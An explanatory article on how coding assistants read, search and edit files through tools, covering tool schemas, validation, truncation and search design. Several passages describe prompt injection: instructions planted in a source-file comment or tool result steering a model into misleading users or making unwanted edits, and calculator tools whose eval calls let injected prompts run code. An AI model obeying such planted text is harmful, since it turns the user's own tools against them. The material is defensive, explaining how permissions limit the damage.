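# File tools for language model assistants: how reading, writing and patching interfaces work, and how their permissions bound the damage of prompt injection

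## How a language model reads and changes files through tools

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It cannot open a file, search a folder or save a change. When a coding product such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex edits code on someone's computer, ordinary software makes the edit, and the model supplies text specifying it. Engineers call this software the harness. It gives the model tools, carries out the model's requests to use them and returns the results. A model and its harness together make up an assistant.

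Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs and outputs look like, and the model determines when to use them, but "the model never runs anything on its own". The model receives a description of each tool beforehand and a result afterwards, but not the tool's code. If a tool named "read_file" returned the wrong file, only the returned text could reveal the mistake to the model.

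*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven assistants, nearly all of them for programming. It identifies seven parts of a harness: the loop that alternates between model and tools, the connection to the model, the tools, memory management, safety and permissions, coordination of several agents, and extensions. In the smaller systems, some of these parts are rudimentary or deliberately left out. Codex has about 1.1 million lines of code, while the core of Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, has roughly 100 lines and a single tool, which runs shell commands. Yet Mini-SWE-Agent's developers report results in the same range as those of much larger systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The results come from different models and dates, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the systems, but they do suggest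 that the basic mechanism needs very little software.

### The tool-call loop

An exchange starts when the harness sends the model the user's message along with the tool definitions. Each definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the parameters the tool accepts. The schema's design affects how well models use the tool. The model receives the definitions as text, like the rest of its input. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, they go into the system message (the standing instructions at the head of the conversation) in a syntax the models learned in training. They take up part of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and developers pay for them as input. The editing tool described in Anthropic's *Text editor tool* adds 974 tokens on recent Claude models.

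The model may then answer the user directly, or it may write a tool call, which names one tool and gives its arguments. Commercial interfaces mostly express calls in JSON, a text notation for structured data, and give each call an identifier. The harness parses the call and checks that the tool exists, that the arguments fit the schema and that the assistant is allowed to take that kind of action. If the call passes, the harness executes it, appends the tool result to the conversation under the same identifier and sends the conversation back to the model. The model then writes another call or a final answer. In Anthropic's interface, each reply includes a "stop reason", which the harness can use to determine whether to repeat these steps.

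*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of tool use in which the mechanism is easy to see. The model wrote its calls into the middle of ordinary prose. Whenever it produced a special marker where a result should go, the software interrupted generation, ran the calculator or search engine, inserted the output and let the model continue. Present interfaces put calls and results in separate messages, but the model still continues from a tool result as it does from any other text.

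Tool calls often go wrong, and harnesses handle the errors differently. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to browse the web through a short list of text commands. The software ignored anything else the model wrote but still counted it towards the maximum number of actions. Harnesses today can return the reason for a failure as a tool result, which helps the model correct the call. For example, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, if a call lacks a required parameter, Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

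When a reply hits the length limit partway through a tool call, software that repairs the broken-off JSON can produce arguments that pass validation but lack their ending. A tool that writes files could then save an incomplete file. Pi, one of the assistants in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, refuses every tool call in a reply that has hit the limit.

A model can make several tool calls in a single reply. Claude Code runs file reads and searches side by side but executes edits and shell commands one after another. The loop may not end on its own. In *ReAct*, an influential early design, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that their model could get stuck repeating the same steps. Developers handle this differently. Google's Gemini CLI stops after 100 turns by default, OpenCode asks the user for permission after three identical calls in a row, and Pi sets no limit.

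Some assistants don't use formal tool calls. Aider, one of the older open-source programs, has the model write edits in a fixed notation within its answer, and the harness extracts and applies them. The security questions are nearly the same, because software still turns part of the model's text into changes on disk.

### Changing one line of billing.py

Suppose that a user wants the rate in the function `invoice()` raised from 0.20 to 0.21, and only there. The code sits in a file named billing.py in the workspace, the directory where the assistant does its work. The task is slightly awkward because the line `rate = 0.20` occurs in two functions. The user has not named the file, so the model starts with a search (tool names differ between products, and these are generic):

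```json
{"id": "call_1", "name": "search",
 "input": {"pattern": "rate = 0.20"}}
```

The harness runs the search and returns two matches, on lines 2 and 6 of billing.py. The matches alone do not show which line belongs to `invoice()`, so the next call requests the file:

```json
{"id": "call_2", "name": "read_file",
 "input": {"path": "billing.py"}}
```

The tool result contains the text of the file with line numbers:

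```
1  def quote(amount):
2      rate = 0.20
3      return amount * (1 + rate)
4
5  def invoice(amount):
6      rate = 0.20
7      return amount * (1 + rate)
```

Line 6 is the one to change. The model now writes an edit in the form of an exact string replacement, which gives the old text and the new text (`\n` stands for a line break):

```json
{"id": "call_3", "name": "replace_text",
 "input": {"path": "billing.py",
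  "old_text": "def invoice(amount):\n    rate = 0.20",
  "new_text": "def invoice(amount):\n    rate = 0.21"}}
```

The old text includes the first line of the function because this kind of tool requires text that occurs exactly once in the file. If the model had sent only `rate = 0.20`, the harness would have found two matches and returned an error. The longer text matches only once, so the harness saves the changed file and returns a short confirmation. The model then writes its final answer, that the rate in `invoice()` is now 0.21.

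The job took four replies from the model, three with a tool call and one with the answer. After the edit, the model received a confirmation but did not see the file again. The confirmation shows only that the harness replaced the text, so Anthropic advises developers to run tests after an edit or otherwise check that the code still works.

All the model's information about billing.py came from tool results. An error analysis by Yao and colleagues shows how much this dependence can help and hurt. They gave a model a simple search tool for Wikipedia, had it answer questions that required more than one article, and examined 50 wrong answers by hand. In 23% of them, the search had returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering. Yet none of the 50 failed because of invented facts, which accounted for 56% of the failures when the same model reasoned without the tool. The sample is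 small and the model is old, but the pattern is what one would expect from a system that continues from whatever text it receives.

### From browser commands to coding assistants

Researchers developed the pattern before companies offered it commercially. For WebGPT, in 2021, Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same text-based browser as the model. For ReAct, in 2022, Yao and colleagues found that a large model could alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations without such training, given one to six worked examples in the prompt. For Toolformer, in early 2023, Schick and colleagues had a model generate its own training examples of tool calls and kept only the calls whose results made the following text easier to predict. On June 13, 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* brought the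 idea to a major commercial interface, introducing versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to recognise when a request called for a function and to write the arguments in JSON. In *OpenAI* (2023), a blog note published the same day, the programmer Simon Willison described this as the ReAct pattern with models fine-tuned to execute it. Anthropic released a ready-made editing tool in October 2024 and three further versions of it in 2025. OpenAI now has its own editing tool, described in *Apply Patch*, which uses patches (texts that list changes for a program to apply). By July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues had counted more than two dozen actively maintained coding harnesses besides the ones they had studied, including products from GitHub, Amazon and xAI.

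With a vendor-defined editing tool, the vendor specifies the notation, but the developer still writes the code that changes the files. This can be harder than it sounds. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic API*, reported that he tried to have Claude write that code from the documentation and gave up before he had a working program. Anthropic states that it trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with these exact tools, so Claude calls them more reliably and recovers from errors better than it would with a custom tool for the same job. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures to support it.

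### Permission, least privilege and prompt injection

A permission lets a tool act on certain objects in certain ways, such as reading any file in the workspace or writing to billing.py alone. It limits an assistant only where software enforces it. For example, according to its description, OpenCode's edit tool returns an error if the model has not read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks reads.

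Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. To change `invoice()`, the model needs permission to search and read the workspace and write to one file, but no access to the internet, e-mail or the rest of the disk. OpenAI recommends a modest version of this when it advises developers to restrict edits to allowed directories.

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user. The text may be in a web page, an e-mail or a comment in a source file, and it typically reaches the model through a tool result, in the same conversation as the user's request.

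When OpenAI launched function calling, its announcement mentioned a proof-of-concept exploit in which untrusted data from a tool's output led a model to perform unintended actions, though Willison pointed out that it did not use the term prompt injection. OpenAI advised developers to take in information only from trusted tools and to have users confirm actions with real-world impact, such as sending an e-mail or making a purchase. The first recommendation is hard to follow for an assistant that works on files, because a trustworthy file tool can still return a file that a stranger wrote, and people use these assistants to examine downloaded code and other people's documents. Confirmation seems better suited to an occasional purchase than to the dozens of small edits in an afternoon of programming.

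An assistant's tools also determine what an attacker can do through it. If the model followed instructions planted in a comment in billing.py, it could mislead the user about the code even with only search and read tools. With the edit tool, it could also change the rate in both functions, or anything else in the file. If it could run shell commands or send data over the network, the damage might extend well beyond the workspace. Checking that each call is well formed would not help, because the harmful edit would have the same form as the one the user wanted. The harness could withhold the edit tool, but then the assistant could not change the 0.20 rate in `invoice()` as the user wanted.

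## Describing a tool to the model

In the billing.py example, the model had to choose among `search`, `read_file` and `replace_text` using only their definitions. Developers write those definitions, and a badly worded one can make a good program hard for a model to use.

*AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Netflix, distinguishes a tool's definition, which shapes what the model expects before a call, from its code, which determines the results and errors that come back. The name and description in the definition mostly help the model choose between tools. If one tool searches file names and another searches file contents, the descriptions need to make the difference clear. The parameter schema lists the name and type of each parameter a call may contain, and which ones the model can leave out. Parameter names also matter because the model reads them as text.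 PA-Tool, an earlier method that *AT-AT* cites, renames parts of the schema to match the naming conventions a model learned in training.

Many tool descriptions are poor. Hasan and colleagues examined 856 tools from 103 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. A rate that high suggests a strict definition of a defect, so it is more informative that fuller descriptions raised the median rate of task success, though the models also took more steps. When the server is an outside one, a stranger writes the descriptions and can use them to steer the model maliciously.

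### Checking the form of a call

Most harnesses check a call against the schema only after the model has written it, so the model must reply again if an argument is missing or has the wrong type. Some harnesses repair small mistakes themselves. Barbaste and colleagues report that Hermes, an open-source assistant from Nous Research, converts the text "42" into the number 42 where the schema requires a number, because its developers had observed open models making this mistake. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), which compares the source code of 13 open-source coding assistants, describes a more roundabout solution in AutoCodeRover. The model names the tools it needs in prose, and a second model call turns the prose into JSON, with up to five retries. This can add 15 model calls over a long search.

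At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one. Under constrained decoding, the software first sets the probability of any token that could not continue a valid call to zero. After `{"path":`, for example, only the start of a string can follow. The finished call cannot lack a bracket, contain an unknown parameter or have a number where the schema requires text, although a reply that hits its length limit can still break off halfway. The same technique works with other notations, and one variant of Codex's patch tool uses a grammar in this way.

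Both methods deal only with form. Suppose that the workspace also contains an old copy of the billing code, and the model sends this call:

```json
{"id": "call_3", "name": "replace_text",
 "input": {"path": "archive/billing.py",
  "old_text": "def invoice(amount):\n    rate = 0.20",
  "new_text": "def invoice(amount):\n    rate = 0.21"}}
```

The call includes all three arguments, and all are strings. The file exists inside the workspace and contains the old text exactly once. The harness therefore makes the edit and accurately confirms it, even though this is the wrong file.

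Ravichandran and colleagues recorded a mistake of this kind in a simulation of a telephone company's customer service. A customer had used up the data allowance on line L1002. The model looked up the customer, received the identifiers of three lines and queried L1001, overlooking that its phone number was not the caller's. It then enabled roaming on L1001 and diagnosed that line instead of L1002. Every call was valid. The model stopped at L1001 in 7 of 30 trials. When the toolset included a new tool that went directly from a phone number to its line, the model found the right one in all 5 trials. Five trials are few, but the result fits the obvious explanation, which is that the model did better because the new tool removed the step where the mistake happened.

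### A calculator

A calculator is about the smallest tool that has all the parts:

```json
{"name": "calculate",
 "description": "Evaluate an arithmetic expression and return the number. Accepts numbers, + - * / ** and parentheses. Variables and function calls return an error.",
 "input_schema": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
   "expression": {"type": "string",
    "description": "For example: 240 * (1 + 0.21)"}},
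  "required": ["expression"],
  "additionalProperties": false}}
```

If the model sends the expression in the example, the harness returns 290.4, the total of an invoice for 240 at the new rate.

Developers delegate arithmetic to tools because a language model writes the digits of an answer one token at a time, as it writes prose. It can get a digit in the middle of a long product wrong, and the wrong answer will look like a correct one. Ordinary software does not have this problem. Socket's listing for *calc-mcp-server*, a small calculator package, gives 123456789 × 987654321 as a sample input, with the exact result 121932631112635269.

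The schema requires only that `expression` be a string, so it accepts any text. Constrained decoding could limit the model to arithmetic, but the developer of a calculator shared by many assistants cannot count on all of them to use constrained decoding. The tool's safety therefore depends on what its code does with the text.

One approach is to parse the expression into a tree of numbers and operations and check every element against a short list of permitted ones. If the text contains anything else, such as the name of a function that opens a file, the tool returns an error without running it. The package on Socket does this, and its list also includes a few mathematical functions such as square root and sine. A careful developer would also limit the size of the numbers, since a few nested powers can take a very long time to compute.

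The other approach takes one line of code, which calls Python's built-in function `eval` to evaluate any Python expression. Every sum in the definition above is a valid Python expression, so a developer who tests the tool with sums will find that it works. But Python expressions can also open files and start other programs, so this calculator can do whatever its own process has permission to do. A user who allows an assistant to use it for arithmetic is also allowing the assistant to execute code.

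LangChain, a widely used framework for building applications on language models, made this mistake early. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry dated April 5 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in LLMMathChain, LangChain's component for answering mathematical questions. In versions up to 0.0.131, a prompt injection could run arbitrary code through `exec`, a Python function that runs whole programs. An attacker could therefore use a tool meant for calculation to control whatever the program could reach. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for the same flaw, rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10.

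By July 2023, LLMMathChain was using numexpr, a library for numerical expressions. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631*, the library's evaluation function called `eval` without properly cleaning its input, so arbitrary code could run again. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) lists LangChain 0.0.308 as the fixed version and notes that LangChain does not require numexpr.

Developers still make the same mistake. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44717* (2026) describes an MCP calculator server that passed expressions to `eval` until version 0.1.1. The record at GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, has "Prompt Injection to RCE" (remote code execution) in its title, though the attached assessment lists no known exploitation. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-55546* (2026) reported a similar flaw in QWED-MCP, a tool for verifying mathematical claims. Its code used `parse_expr`, a function in the mathematics library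 SymPy that calls `eval` despite its name. To know what a calculator tool can do, a developer has to trace the expression to the library function that evaluates it.

### Many narrow tools or one shell

A shell tool also takes a single string, which the harness runs as a command, but here that power is intended. Rombaut found that assistants whose models choose their own steps could all read, search, edit and execute code, however many tools they used to do so. Mini-SWE-Agent does all four with its shell. Moatless Tools, a research system, has 37 types of action, including separate ones for finding a class, a function and a snippet of code.

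Barbaste and colleagues found an even wider range in July 2026:

| Assistant | Built-in tools |
|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 1 |
| Pi | 7 (4 offered by default) |
| Mistral Vibe | 12+ |
| OpenCode | 17 |
| OpenHands | 25+ |
| Codex | 25–30 |
| Gemini CLI | 35+ |
| Claude Code | 43 |
| Hermes | 69 |
| OpenClaw | 109+ |

Aider, the eleventh system, has no callable tools by Rombaut's count. OpenClaw is a personal assistant for messaging services that passes coding work to other assistants, so the highest figure for a coding assistant is Hermes's 69. The counts depend on what one includes. Rombaut counted at least 17 tools for Gemini CLI a few months earlier, about half the later count.

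There is a further reason to be cautious about the figure for Claude Code. Anthropic distributes the program in compiled form, and Rombaut left it out of his study because there was no published source. Barbaste and colleagues based everything they report about its internals on a publicly circulating source snapshot from March 2026, and they warn that the July product may differ.

Large toolsets use up context. If all 43 definitions were as long as the one for Anthropic's editing tool, which is 974 tokens, they would take about 42,000 tokens before the user typed anything. In the snapshot, Claude Code sends only a core set at the start, and the model can find the others with a search tool, by keyword or exact name. This is called deferred loading. Codex defers tools from MCP servers by default and ranks search results by how well their wording matches the query. If the definitions of outside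 tools would exceed 10% of the context window, Hermes replaces them with three tools for searching, describing and calling the rest. Mistral Vibe has a similarly named setting, but it only delays the connection to the server. Once the server is connected, the harness gives the model every definition.

With deferred loading, the model must use a call to search for a tool, and it may never search if nothing suggests that the tool exists. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a related problem in OpenDev, an open-source assistant. An early version assembled its prompt on the first call, and tools registered later were missing from it until someone refreshed it by hand.

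Developers also leave out definitions to restrict what a model can do. OpenDev can hand part of a job to a second model instance, which receives definitions only for the tools on its own list. Prometheus, one of the systems in Rombaut's study, gives the model a single tool for running commands when it verifies a fix. AutoCodeRover provides eight tools in its search phase, all of which only search and read. This approach works less well for a shell, because the same tool can list a directory or delete it.

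The loss is easy to see with billing.py. Instead of calling `replace_text`, the model could have sent a shell command:

```
sed -i '6s/0.20/0.21/' billing.py
```

The shell command is shorter, but if someone had inserted a line at the top of the file in the meantime, it would have found nothing to replace on line 6 and finished without an error. It also needs a different form on a Mac, as Mini-SWE-Agent's instructions to the model point out. The larger difficulty for the harness is that the whole command is one string. With `replace_text`, the harness can compare the path with the workspace and show the user the old and new text side by side, whereas with the shell it would have to work out that `sed` writes to the file when `-i` is present and otherwise only prints. Mistral Vibe parses shell commands before running them so that it can apply its permission rules. Claude Code's instructions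 tell the model not to use the shell where a dedicated tool exists, on the grounds that dedicated tools make its work easier for the user to understand and review.

A shell may be enough to get the job done. Models have seen a great many shell commands in training, one command can combine several steps, and Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores are close to those of far larger systems. Some evidence points the other way. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lin and colleagues started from a similar shell-only harness and had software improve it automatically. The improved harness reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and Lin and colleagues credited the added tools, intermediate software and long-term memory, but not the system message. This result does not show how much narrow tools help on their own. The stronger argument for narrow tools is that a harness can check calls to them.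 Those checks help much less when the assistant also has an unrestricted shell, because a model following a planted instruction could use the shell instead.

### Rewriting definitions from past mistakes

If tool definitions matter, rewriting them should change how well the same model performs. Ravichandran and colleagues tested this with AT-AT, a program in which one model improves the tools that another model uses. The optimising model receives the tools' source files and records of past attempts and their scores, and looks for places where the tools hindered the other model. Its instructions forbid building answers to particular tasks into the tools. The edited files must pass a syntax check, and the researchers then test the new tools on tasks that the optimising model has not seen.

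For coding, they used the tools of OpenCode, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the optimising model and Claude Opus 4.5 doing the tasks. The benchmarks were TerminalBench-2, which consists of long command-line tasks, and TBLite, a lighter substitute. The optimising model had permission to change the code, but the accepted versions changed only two descriptions for each benchmark. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved at least once in one, three or ten attempts:

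| Benchmark | Attempts | Original descriptions | Rewritten descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench-2 | 1 | 49.32 | 51.36 |
| TerminalBench-2 | 3 | 59.43 | 61.34 |
| TerminalBench-2 | 10 | 68.18 | 70.45 |
| TBLite | 1 | 75.60 | 77.20 |
| TBLite | 3 | 88.65 | 89.63 |
| TBLite | 10 | 94.00 | 94.00 |

Many of the edits documented what the code already did. The search tool returned at most 100 matches, and the reading tool cut off its output at about 50 kilobytes, but neither tool's description had mentioned the limit. Another edit removed a warning that the writing tool would fail on an existing file the model had not read first. That warning resembles the claim about OpenCode's edit tool for which Barbaste and colleagues found no supporting code.

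The gains are small, and the researchers report no significance tests for them. In their customer-service experiment, a rival method returned a toolset byte-for-byte identical to the original but scored 0.92 percentage points lower over 30 trials per task, which gives an idea of the noise. Improvements of one or two points on the coding benchmarks could be real, but they are weak evidence on their own.

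The team also rewrote descriptions for three of Netflix's internal MCP servers, using tasks from two weeks of real traffic. On 26 held-out tasks, tool calls fell from 411 to 295 and failed calls from 88 to 47. The model completed two more tasks, both on the same server, but a separate answer-quality score fell on the other two servers. The evidence that the rewrites reduced wasted calls therefore seems stronger than the evidence that they improved answers.

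In the customer-service experiment, on a benchmark named τ²-bench-verified, AT-AT changed code as well as descriptions. The success rate on telephone-company tasks rose from 29.50% to 36.75%, a statistically significant gain. A version limited to descriptions reached 31.17%, which was not a statistically significant gain, but it also started from a different prompt, so the difference between the two versions may not be due to the code changes alone. ToolObserver, an earlier method that revises only documentation, reached 40.50% on the same tasks when GPT-5.6 Sol did the optimising. AT-AT, with permission to change code, reached 47.58% with that model, but with Kimi K3 the two methods were less than a point apart. Rewriting descriptions can help a good deal, but changing what the tool returns can fix problems that no description will.

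### Results and error messages

In an airline task from the same experiment, a customer demanded a refund, claiming to have booked ten hours earlier. The original lookup tool returned the booking date, and the model, which also had the current date, accepted the claim and issued the refund. The revised tool calculated the time since booking and returned 320.95 hours, with a note that the booking was outside the 24-hour limit, and the model refused the refund.

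Error messages benefit from the same treatment. If the model in the billing.py example had sent only `rate = 0.20` as the old text, the harness could have returned "Error: edit failed", and the model would have had to guess whether the path, the text or the permission was at fault. A more useful message would be:

```
No change made. old_text occurs 2 times in billing.py (lines 2 and 6).
Include a neighbouring line so that it matches only once.
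```

This error message says that the file is unchanged, identifies the argument at fault, gives the facts the model needs and suggests a next call that could work. If the text did not occur at all, the message would instead have to tell the model to reread the file and copy the text exactly. OpenCode's edit tool already returned a different error in each case, and one of AT-AT's edits added the advice about rereading and copying to the tool's description.

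A search can return an empty list because nothing matched or because it lacked permission to look, so a model may report that something does not exist when it could not access it. On one of the Netflix servers, AT-AT could not change the code, so it added a warning about this to the tool descriptions. Returning a different message in each case would be more reliable.

When Agentless, a system in Rombaut's study, runs on Anthropic's models, its editing tool answers every call with "File is successfully edited", regardless of what the call contained. The software collects the edits and applies them later. This is a convenient way to get edits in a fixed format, but the model gets no error message if it misquotes the old text.

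## Searching, listing and reading files

Before the model could change line 6 of billing.py, it had to find the file and read it. In larger projects, finding and reading files is most of the work. Rombaut cites a study by Majgaonkar and colleagues in which more of three coding assistants' activity went to navigating the repository (the project's files and their history) than to writing changes. Failed attempts were 12–82% longer than successful ones.

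### Listing and searching

A listing tool takes a path and often a depth, the number of folder levels to include:

```json
{"id": "call_1", "name": "list_files",
 "input": {"path": ".", "depth": 2}}
```

The harness returns names but no contents:

```
archive/billing.py
billing.py
logs/app.log
reports.py
tests/test_billing.py
Not listed (ignored): node_modules/, settings.local
```

At depth 1, the result would include the folder `archive/` but not the old copy of the billing code inside it. Without a limit, a single folder of downloaded packages could add thousands of names. Listing tools therefore often leave out hidden files and anything in the project's .gitignore file, which lists files the version-control program git should not track. Leaving these files out causes trouble when the user wants one of them changed. Without the last line of the result above, the model could conclude that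 `settings.local` does not exist.

Search tools come in two kinds. One matches file names against a pattern such as `**/*billing*.py`, where `**` stands for any number of folders. The other searches file contents and usually returns the path, line number and text of each matching line. It often accepts a folder or a file-name pattern to narrow the search. At least six of the eleven assistants studied by Barbaste and colleagues use ripgrep, a fast successor to grep, the standard command-line search program.

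A content search can easily return nothing even when the relevant text exists. The pattern `rate = 0.20` does not match `rate=0.20` or `RATE = 0.2`, and ripgrep skips hidden, ignored and binary files by default. Most content search tools use regular expressions, patterns in which some characters have special meanings. A full stop matches any character, so `0.20` also matches `0x20`, and a search for `invoice(` can fail with an error because the bracket opens a group.

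A search can also match far too much, so tools cap the results. OpenCode stops at 100. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a research system with a stricter rule. If a search has more than 50 matches, the harness returns none of them, only a message suggesting a more specific query. This requires an extra call but prevents the model from treating a partial list as complete. If a user wants a function renamed everywhere and the tool returns 100 of its 130 uses without indicating that there are more, the model will probably leave 30 unchanged.

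### Reading, and what it costs

A reading tool takes a path and usually a range of lines. In Anthropic's editing tool, the range `[101, 200]` returns lines 101 through 200, and an end value of -1 means the end of the file. The result normally has a number in front of each line, so the model can refer to a place or request the lines around a search match. The numbers are not part of the file, so an edit will fail if the model includes them in the text to be replaced.

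If a tool decodes a spreadsheet, compiled program or other binary file as text, the model receives pages of meaningless characters. A short error message with the file's type and size is more useful. Some assistants, including Aider, can pass images to models that support image input.

Text files also take up context. At 10 tokens a line, a 400-line file takes up 4,000 tokens and a 100-line excerpt takes up 1,000. A 20,000-line log takes up 200,000, which would have filled the context window of Claude 3 Opus in 2024.

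The same lines also count as input more than once, because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model after each tool call. If the model writes ten replies after reading the 400-line file, those lines add up to 40,000 tokens of input, compared with 10,000 for the window. Vendors charge less for repeated input that they have cached, but it still takes up room in the context window. Fan and colleagues, whom Rombaut cites, measured this growth in five assistants and found that failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones.

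Unrelated text can also make the answers worse. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) describes how accuracy falls as unrelated text accumulates, a problem practitioners call context rot.

Reading a file in small windows saves no tokens if the model eventually needs the whole file. Four windows of 100 lines contain the same 4,000 tokens and take four calls. For the log, it makes more sense to search for the error first and read only the lines around it. *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes another solution, in which a second model receives the numbered file and a question, and returns only the relevant line ranges. This keeps the rest of the file out of the main model's context, though having the second model read it still costs money.

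### Truncation

Suppose billing.py has grown to 400 lines and `invoice()` now starts on line 250. The model requests the file, and the tool returns the first 100 lines with no notice that the rest is missing. The result looks like a complete file without an `invoice()` function. The model might tell the user that the function does not exist, or add a new one at the end. The new function would then replace the old one without an error message, because Python uses the later of two definitions with the same name.

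One more line in the tool result can prevent this:

```
[Lines 1-100 of 400. To continue, call read_file
 with "start_line": 101.]
```

The model now has the file's length and the continuation offset, the line from which to resume. It can read on, or search for `def invoice` and go straight to line 250. The SWE-agent viewer similarly shows the file's path, its total length, and the number of lines omitted above and below each window.

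Developers can easily leave out the notice that a file was cut. Anthropic's editing tool has an optional setting, `max_characters`, that limits the length of a file view. The documentation tells developers to cut the contents to that length but does not tell them to add a notice. A cut by characters can also end in the middle of a line, and the next view should then start from the beginning of that line.

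Stating the limit in the tool definition, as one of the rewritten OpenCode descriptions did, helps the model plan. Results still need the notice, because the definition can't show whether a particular result has reached the limit.

### What SWE-agent's tests found

In 2024, Yang and colleagues measured how much such details matter by running SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes. They then changed one part of the interface at a time, a method called ablation. The full interface had a 100-line viewer, a search that returned a compact list of all matches, and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors.

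| Interface | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full interface | 18.0 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| Editor without the syntax check | 15.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |
| All earlier tool results kept in full | 15.0 |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3 |
| Ordinary shell only | 11.0 |

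The model did worse with one of the search tools than with no search commands, when it could still use grep in the shell. That search tool worked like the search box in a text editor, with commands for the next and previous match. The model tended to step through every match, which could use up its context window or its budget of $4 per task.

The syntax check addressed mistakes that tended to lead to more mistakes. On the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, 51.7% of runs included at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2% after one failure. With the check, the harness discarded a broken edit and returned the error with the code before and after the edit, so the model could try again from a working file.

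On 300 tasks, a difference of 2.3 percentage points is only seven tasks, so the smaller gaps in the table could be noise. The losses from the whole-file viewer (16 tasks), the one-at-a-time search (18) and the missing edit command (23) are less likely to be noise.

These scores are out of date because they come from a single model that is now several generations old. Mini-SWE-Agent, a later program from the SWE-agent team, gives the model only a shell, with no special viewer, search or editor, and keeps the full history. Barbaste and colleagues say it reportedly solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4 Turbo with only a shell solved 11.0% of SWE-bench Lite. The two benchmarks differ, but such a large gap must be mostly due to better models.

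A strong model now seems able to fix many bugs without the aids that helped GPT-4 Turbo. Finding out whether those aids still improve results would take matched runs of the same model with and without them, but the experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that some added tools still help. Windows and caps save tokens even when they do not change the outcome. If a tool shortens its output without marking the cut, it can mislead a strong model as easily as a weak one, because neither receives the missing lines.

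### Pattern search, syntax and embeddings

Pattern search requires the model to guess the words in the code. If a user asks where the program adds sales tax, a search for "tax" will not find `amount * (1 + rate)`. Embedding search tries to solve this. Software splits the files into chunks, and an encoder model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors near each other. The encoder also turns the question into a vector, and the tool returns the chunks with the nearest vectors.

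Syntax-aware search uses the structure of the code. A language server, the program that provides "go to definition" in code editors, can return the places that use `invoice()` and leave out comments that contain the word.

Barbaste and colleagues searched the source code of all eleven assistants for embedding libraries and vector databases, and found none that uses embeddings to retrieve code. OpenClaw uses embeddings by default, but only to search past conversations. To find code, the assistants mainly search for patterns in file contents and file names. Aider unusually sends the model a map of the repository. It builds the map by extracting function and class names with a parser and ranking them by relevance, within a default budget of 1,024 tokens.

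Barbaste and colleagues argue that code changes too fast for an index to stay current, that code already has an exact structure that tools can search, and that every programming environment comes with good search programs. These are sensible reasons, but the absence of embeddings from eleven products does not show that embeddings find code less accurately. Most of the eleven also run in a terminal, whereas Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues associate indexed search with assistants built into editors, such as Cursor.

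In their own experiment, indexed search did better than a design in which a main model delegates pattern search to a second model. On questions about whole repositories that required no edits, indexed search answered 65.2% correctly and the delegated design 46.2%. Indexed search also cost less than half as much per correct answer. However, 41.8% of the delegated design's failures occurred at the hand-off between the two models, often ending in a confident wrong answer. The result is therefore evidence against that kind of delegation at least as much as against grep.

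In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the search step on its own. They gave search programs descriptions of real code changes and checked how highly each program ranked the files that the changes had edited. To represent pattern search, they used BM25, which ranks files by the query's words and gives rare words more weight, so it was more capable than plain grep. Earlier comparisons had often split files into small chunks for both methods, which suits embedding models but puts BM25 at a disadvantage. When BM25 searched whole files, the embedding model's lead on edited issue descriptions shrank from 0.121 to 0.034, on a scale from 0 to 1.

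They then had a language model read each description and guess identifiers, file names and error terms to add to the BM25 query:

| Descriptions of changes | Embeddings | BM25 | BM25 with guessed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited issue descriptions | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Developers' own text, 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| Developers' own text, 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Developers' own text, 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

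With the guessed terms, BM25 did best in every row, though its lead over embeddings was statistically significant only in the first. The language model may have been trained on some of these repositories, which would make its guesses unusually good. Still, an assistant's model makes similar guesses when it turns a user's request into a search pattern, and the assistant can try again if the first guess fails.

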